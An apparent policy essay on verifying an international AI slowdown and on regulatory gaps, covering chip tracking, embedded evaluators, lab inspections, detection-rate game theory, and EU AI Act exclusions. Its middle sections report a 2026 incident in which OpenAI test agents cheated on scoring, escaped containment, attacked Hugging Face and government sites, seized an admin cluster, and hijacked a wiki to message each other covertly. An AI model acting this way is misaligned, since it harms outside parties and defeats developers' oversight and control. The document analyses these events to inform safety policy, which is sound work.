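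AI leaves traces too. In their AI Frontiers magazine article *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) suggest starting with the production and sales records of the few companies that make advanced chips. Officials would compare the total number of chips with the number in declared data centers, then check further using satellite images and electricity consumption. A can get such records from its own suppliers, but it would need B's help to count chips made in B.

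We can already learn a good deal from public records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used trade data, company registers and Chinese government records to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, and to examine who owns an importer that has handled $4.6bn of chips.

The total is much less certain. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) whom Tavenner interviewed, compares smuggling to an iceberg because investigators don't know how much they have missed. If they had found 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 if half were hidden and a million if 90% were. An error of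 that size might not matter much for an export control, which only has to make chips scarce, but during a pause it could conceal an entire frontier project.

### Location checks on chips

Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five ways to check a chip's location and found that only physical inspections and ping-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough for their purposes. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from a chip within 1,000 km of the server. This is precise enough to rule out a distant country but not to identify a building. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The researchers would keep inspections as a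 supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require checks on the location of exported chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do such checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). They never put this in writing. Since December 2025, Nvidia has offered customers a monitoring tool that could indicate which country their chips are in, though the company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

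Republicans want to put chip restrictions in the annual defense bill, and House Speaker Mike Johnson sees a growing consensus for limits, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Even if the Chip Security Act passes in December, its checks may not start until late 2027, because the March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes this delay and that the department can choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits. Rehman would make inspections random or announce them at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors do. Congress could make that change by editing a word or two of the bill.

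The bill would help A enforce its export controls more than it would help with a pause, because it applies to exported chips that American rules cover. A pause would require the same checks on B's own chips, and B would want to check the chips inside A.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Somebody has to see the work to know what chips are being used for. Outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem began much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator instead works inside the company, with access much like an employee's.

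Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators internal access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, such as details of its computing power and training, so evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can make METR remove some sensitive findings, so a government relying on the published version would need to know what kinds of information were missing.

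OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes access within set limits and a right to tell the public what those limits were. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

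These evaluators look for unsafe models, but one of their methods would also work for detecting treaty breaches. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer. One such claim might be "We have trained nothing above the ceiling since March 1", which someone with access to the company's computing logs could check.

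B's government would also have to trust the evaluators. American companies chose METR and Apollo and can decline to invite them back. Leicht, in *Send Them In*, thinks evaluators could become more adversarial if the government made their presence mandatory, but concedes that people who spend every day with a company's staff may grow too friendly toward the company. He considers METR the closest to able to do the whole job, Apollo not far behind, and the few other organizations still a long way off. He also notes that the Chinese Communist Party already places its own people across most of the industry. But they answer to Beijing, so their presence would not reassure Washington.

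### Whole-lab inspections

Choussat and Khoja propose that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's frontier laboratories. The inspectors would have broad physical access to offices and data centers, could question employees, and would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. AI systems would help them search the records. Most of this information already exists, since companies keep logs of their experiments and often record employees' screens.

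With that much access, inspectors could enforce limits that outsiders could not. For example, a treaty might forbid AI systems from doing AI research on their own, and inspectors would ask what each of the jobs using the most computing power was for. A treaty could also limit post-training, the stage in which developers teach a finished base model particular skills, such as by allowing new training in medicine but not in hacking.

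The drawback is that each country would learn nearly everything about the other's AI work. Choussat and Khoja reply that this would change little, because employees move between companies and spies can already steal most secrets. They may be right about any single secret, but spies have to work for each one and can't be sure they have them all. Suppose three months of A's six-month lead come from better methods and three from better chips. If B's firm learned those methods through inspections and the pause then ended, A's firm would restart only three months ahead.

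Inspecting AI laboratories has been compared to the work of the American and Soviet inspectors who counted warheads by hand. Those inspectors could count a warhead without learning how to build one, but someone who reads a laboratory's code learns how its models work. A narrower inspection would expose less. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring equipment.

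Engineers are also trying to prove facts about a data center without revealing anything else. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example of proving that a group of chips is only running models, not training them, while keeping the models and data private. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100s where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures as well as the successes. These trials use a few racks, while a frontier training run uses thousands of chips.

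### How often cheating has to be caught

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. The payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma show how much confidence is enough. If both countries keep the pause, B gets 3. If B races in secret and A never finds out, B gets 4. If A finds out, it starts racing as well, and B gets 1.

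When A detects cheating with probability d, cheating gives B an average of 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d. Complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3d, so A has to catch cheating at least one time in three. If undetected cheating is worth T instead of 4, the condition becomes

d ≥ (T − 3) / (T − 1).

At T = 10, A has to catch cheating with probability 7/9. Penalties lower the required probability. Suppose A responds to detected cheating with export controls that reduce B's payoff by another 2, to −1.

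| Value of undetected cheating | Detection needed, no penalty | Detection needed, penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 20% |
| 6 | 60% | 43% |
| 10 | 78% | 64% |
| 100 | 98% | 96% |

A government that thinks of AI as an important industry might put T at 4 or 6, and even fairly imperfect monitoring would deter it from cheating. A government that believes the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others has a T closer to 100. It would be tempted to cheat even with a 3% chance of getting away with it, and an ordinary penalty would hardly change that. B's temptation depends on what it believes, even if the belief is mistaken, so people who insist that the race is decisive make a pause harder to enforce.

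A must also catch the cheating before it succeeds. Suppose A has a 23% chance of noticing a secret project each month. If the project takes six months, the chance of noticing it in time is 1 − 0.77⁶, or 79%, which is just enough when T is 10. If it takes only two months, the chance is 41%. A pause is therefore easier to enforce while both countries are still far from the capability they fear, because a cheater would have to stay hidden for longer.

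Several weak methods can catch most cheating when combined. Three independent methods that each catch 40% of cheating would together catch 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. But the methods in the table are not fully independent, because the inspectors' list of sites to visit would come partly from the same chip records that the intelligence agencies use.

False alarms raise the detection rate that A needs. If a country that complies still has a 10% chance of being wrongly accused, and the accusation ends the pause, complying is worth only 2.8. The required detection rate then rises from 33% to 40% when T is 4, and from 78% to 80% when T is 10. The 60-day investigation in the draft pause would help, because it gives B time to clear itself before A's firm restarts.

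If the countries are in an assurance game, B gets only 2 from racing secretly and 3 from complying, so it has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. Each country would still want some evidence that the other sees the race the same way. Persuading B's leaders that superintelligence would endanger them too could therefore do as much for a pause as better monitoring.

### Whether verification is feasible now

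Choussat and Khoja think governments could verify a slowdown today if they wanted to. The skeptics they answer believe that countries will refuse any check that exposes their secrets, and that it will be years before checks that protect secrets can withstand a determined government. Both views could be correct, since Choussat and Khoja assume that governments will accept inspectors and the skeptics assume that they won't. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, take a position between them. They thought that physical access to data centers could often substitute for the ideal technical solutions, many of which did not exist when they wrote.

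The skeptics are right that verification technology isn't ready. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and that AI capabilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by twelve mostly American, Chinese and European researchers, concludes that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. An article in Lawfare says verifying AI agreements is "possible, but it is not trivial."

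Checking looks most feasible at declared laboratories, where inspectors could read the logs, and least feasible at undeclared ones, which A would have to find through chip records and intelligence. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how often all these methods together would catch a secret project. Without one, A can't know whether its detection rate has reached 33%, let alone 78%.

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a study of arms control inspectors, recommends that governments first oversee each other's laboratories directly while preparing for an international body. They could begin cautiously, with a trial of inspections before they agree on a pause. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to find out whether their instruments worked. A and B could each open one data center that runs an older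 model, let the other's inspectors try to work out what the data center had been doing, and compare the inspectors' answers with the logs.

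## Risks that market and trade rules do not reach

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents (copies of a model that carry out computer tasks on their own) took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They were running on OpenAI's computers during a test, and OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack. A market-access rule like country A's would not have applied, because nobody had sold the model.

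Such a rule starts to apply fairly late in a model's life:

| Stage | What could go wrong | Does A's market-access rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | The model attacks outside computers | No |
| Use by the developer's staff | It helps to build a more dangerous model | No |
| Release to customers in A | Customers misuse it | Yes, for the first time |
| Publication of its parameters | Anyone can remove its safeguards | Only to the developer and to businesses in A |
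| Use in other countries | The harm crosses into A | No |

Thieves can copy the parameters at any stage, and an army can use a model that never goes on sale.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. It had not applied all the safeguards that protect its customers. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

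METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Many aimed to cheat on the test. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Nobody had told them to, and some joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside their task.

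According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's scoring program did not run the check they were trying to fool. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet use in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how serious it was. OpenAI discovered the attack only after a security alert on July 19, about a week after the agents broke in.

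METR's account is the best independent evidence, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential information from their report. They had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions.

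Since the attack, OpenAI has acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, adds that models from Meta and Anthropic also escaped controlled environments and that Alabama opened an investigation.

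OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the July attack and tightened its controls. On September 20 another agent got out and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, says that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI was not legally required to take them.

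### Accidents before release

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because the duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not seem to fit that definition.

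The Act places some duties on development. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks that stem from development as well as use, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, even if training has not finished. These duties make sense for a model that the company intends to sell, but it is unclear whether they apply to one that it will never release. OpenAI writes that agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private data from Hugging Face during the July attack. If that model was already on the European market, the reporting duty may have covered its part in the attack.

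In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company eventually told the Commission, which would not say when it was told. The EU's Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to people, property or the environment. It has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without doing measurable damage, although such an incident may be the best warning officials will get.

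A's legislature could close both gaps by requiring developers to report any escape from a test environment, whether or not they plan to sell the model. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the causes of the worst, according to The Decoder. Reporting takes developers very little effort, so the requirement would hardly handicap A. But the reports should go to officials in confidence, because public details could show a rival how close it is.

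Rules on the training itself cost more to follow. In September OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model practices tasks and developers reward success. Safety monitoring during development requires about 20% more computing power, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

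If A required that much monitoring and its firm could not buy more chips, the firm would have five-sixths of its computing power left for research. If its progress slowed in proportion, B's firm would need 6 ÷ (1 − 5/6) = 36 months to close a six-month gap. If export controls held B's firm to 75% of its normal speed, it would never catch up. The monitoring would therefore handicap A slightly but leave it enough time to negotiate with B.

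Short pauses also shrink a developer's lead less than the debate about them suggests. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If A's firm had stopped all its work for that long, its lead would have fallen from six months to a little over five. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports President Trump's objection that the United States is "leading China by a lot". That is a better argument against an open-ended halt than against requiring developers to fix a test environment before they resume.

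A could also extend its training rules to B's firm by requiring any company that sells frontier models in A to contain and monitor all its training, wherever it takes place. The United States does something similar with medicines. Its inspectors visit factories abroad, and it can refuse drugs from a factory that turns inspectors away. B's firm earns $1.6bn a year in A before paying $1bn for tests, so it should accept up to $600m of further costs before it leaves.

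Such a condition would reduce the handicap but not remove it, because B's firm could still leave A's market. B's government would also have to let the inspectors in, and A would need enough of them. When the EU's AI Office gained its new powers in August, the unit responsible for using them had 36 people, according to TNW.

### Staff use and AI that builds AI

A developer's employees often use a model before customers can. Recital 97, in the AI Act's preamble, says the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accordingly count a model as placed on the market if its internal use is essential to a product or affects people's rights in the EU.

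A model that only summarizes staff meetings is therefore exempt, while one that runs part of a customer service probably isn't. A model that does research on its own successor is harder to classify, because no customer receives anything from it yet, but the company may be unable to build its next product without it. Since this is potentially the most dangerous internal use, A's law should name it explicitly instead of leaving the question to a preamble.

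California requires its largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The SAFE AI Act would go further and require government tests before internal use. Those tests could seriously handicap A's firm, which would have to wait before using its best model for research.

Suppose A's firm finishes two models a year and its staff must wait three months before using each one, while B's firm has no such wait. If each new model makes research 20% faster, A's firm loses 0.6 months of progress per model, or 1.2 months a year, so a six-month lead over B's firm lasts five years. If each new model doubles the speed of research, A's firm loses six months a year, and the same lead is gone in one year.

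A could start with a shorter check that the model is safely contained before staff use it. OpenAI already requires a review at that point. A should require longer waits only under an agreement with B, or alongside export controls that slow B's firm by a similar amount.

### Stolen parameters

A thief who copies a model's parameters can run the model without buying anything or passing any tests. The AI Act requires providers to protect models with systemic risk, but Küsters reads this duty, too, as applying only to models on the market. A developer may therefore have no duty under the Act to protect its newest model, usually the one most worth stealing, until its release.

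The July incident suggests that this is a serious gap. After attacking Hugging Face, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An outside thief with that access would have been well placed to look for valuable models. OpenAI responded partly by quarantining the main model's parameters and tightening access to others.

A's legislature could require developers to protect a model from the start of training, a developer-based rule that can nevertheless help a country stay ahead. Suppose A's firm has a 20% chance each year of losing its whole six-month lead to theft, and better security would reduce the chance to 5%. The expected loss would fall from 1.2 months a year to 0.3. If the security slowed research by 5%, it would set the firm back 0.6 months a year, so A would still gain 0.3 months. People who worry about losing the race should support the rule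 as long as it slows research by less than 7.5%.

The firm may not buy this much security voluntarily. It would bear the commercial loss from a theft, but much of the military loss would fall on the country.

### Military and intelligence systems

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* explains that defence and national security policy belong to the member states. The Act still applies to systems with both civilian and military uses, so a company cannot avoid it by also selling a commercial product to an army. But it does not cover systems that an army builds for itself or a contractor builds only for an army.

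A should also define its own exemption by use rather than by customer. Otherwise its firm could call a new model a defence project, skip the tests and release a civilian version later.

A can also impose rules on its own armed forces. A military testing office could run the civilian tests in secret, along with tests for failures that matter in war. This would not necessarily weaken A, because tests that make weapons more reliable are worth running whatever B does. A commander would not want an agent that picks its own targets, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and would want to discover the problem before the enemy did.

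The handicap objection is much stronger against rules that limit what reliable weapons may do. If A required a person to approve every attack and B did not, B's weapons might react faster. A could not use access to its market to change B's policy, because B's army sells nothing there. A would need an arms control agreement, but B is less likely to admit inspectors to a weapons laboratory than to a commercial one.

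### Open-weight models

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were recently four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match the capabilities behind the July attack soon. If the lag stays the same, open models would do so between November 2026 and February 2027. It could take somewhat longer, because testers measured the lag from released models and OpenAI's model was still unreleased.

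*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* notes that the Act's duties apply wherever a provider is based. In principle, then, B's firm must test a very capable model before publishing it in Europe, even for free. But if the firm publishes first, a regulator cannot recall the copies, and a fine would do little to deter a developer with no sales or property in the regulator's country. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, so officials should test what it can do with the refusals removed.

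A regulator has more power over the companies that run these models for others. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 3,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so running the model takes at least 38 chips, which cost about $950,000 at $25,000 each. Most people who want to use a model of that size will need a host, and many hosts have offices or customers in A.

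A's testing office could publish a list of models that have passed, with a digital fingerprint of each file, and forbid hosts from running any other frontier model for customers in A. A host could check the fingerprint in seconds. Any change to the model would alter the fingerprint, so the office would need a quick procedure for modified versions. A could apply the same list to businesses that build a model into products sold there.

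OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to put security duties on hosts, business users and ordinary users, as well as developers. OpenAI competes with open-weight models and would benefit if they became harder to use, so A should write these duties itself and apply them equally to closed models.

The cost to A's software companies could be large. Suppose they spend $1bn a year running an open-weight model from B, and closed models would cost them $4bn. If A banned the open model because nobody had paid for the tests, they would spend an extra $3bn a year while their competitors in B kept using it. A would do better to spend $1bn of public money on testing the model. A rule on hosts does not slow A's model developers, but without public testing it could handicap companies in A that build on B's models.

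Neither rule would stop a criminal group that owns enough chips or rents them abroad. Smaller models are also easier to run privately. Z.AI's November model, a quarter of the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, needs about ten H100s on the same assumptions. The AI Act does not cover personal, non-professional use, and the Elcano Royal Institute points out that monitoring such use would take large-scale surveillance. The remaining tool is criminal law, which is usually enforced after the harm has occurred.

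A ban on publishing the most dangerous models would act earlier. A's developers would lose little if only A adopted it, because they already keep most of their best models closed. But the ban would achieve little while developers in B kept publishing such models, so the futility argument is right here. A would need B to agree to the same limit. B might have its own reasons to accept, since criminals can use a downloaded model against B as easily as against A.

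### Models built and used abroad

If a laboratory in country B trains a model that only people in B use, country A's market-access rule never applies, even if the model attacks a hospital in A. The incidents at OpenAI show that a model can affect another country without a hostile government being involved. Agents in the American company's tests affected Australian government websites, and Australian officials had no opportunity to test the agents.

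If a country makes its training rules a condition of sale, they reach only the foreign developers that want customers there. Australia could threaten OpenAI's Australian sales, for example, but it would have no such leverage over a state laboratory or a company that sells only at home. The courts of the country adopting the rules could hold such a developer liable for damage it caused, though they could collect only if it had property within their reach. Export controls might slow a state laboratory down, but they would not make it more careful.

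A can reduce the damage by strengthening its own defenses. If its firm is six months ahead, A has roughly six months to use the firm's best model to find and fix security flaws before a model from B can exploit them. This does not handicap A, because the repairs are useful whatever B does. They also protect against thieves and downloaded models. But six months may not be enough, because the repairs have to reach old hospital computers as well as new data centers. Biological threats are harder to defend against in advance. A can require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, but a pathogen made in B could still reach A.

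A needs B's cooperation against harms that it cannot block at home. Prompt warning of accidents is a realistic first request, because it reveals much less than an inspection and neither country has to slow down. Governments agreed to similar warnings in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, when they adopted a convention that requires countries to give notice of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbors. The planned hotline between Washington and Beijing could carry such warnings about AI. A useful agreement would cover unreleased models and require warnings within hours, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only a few days.
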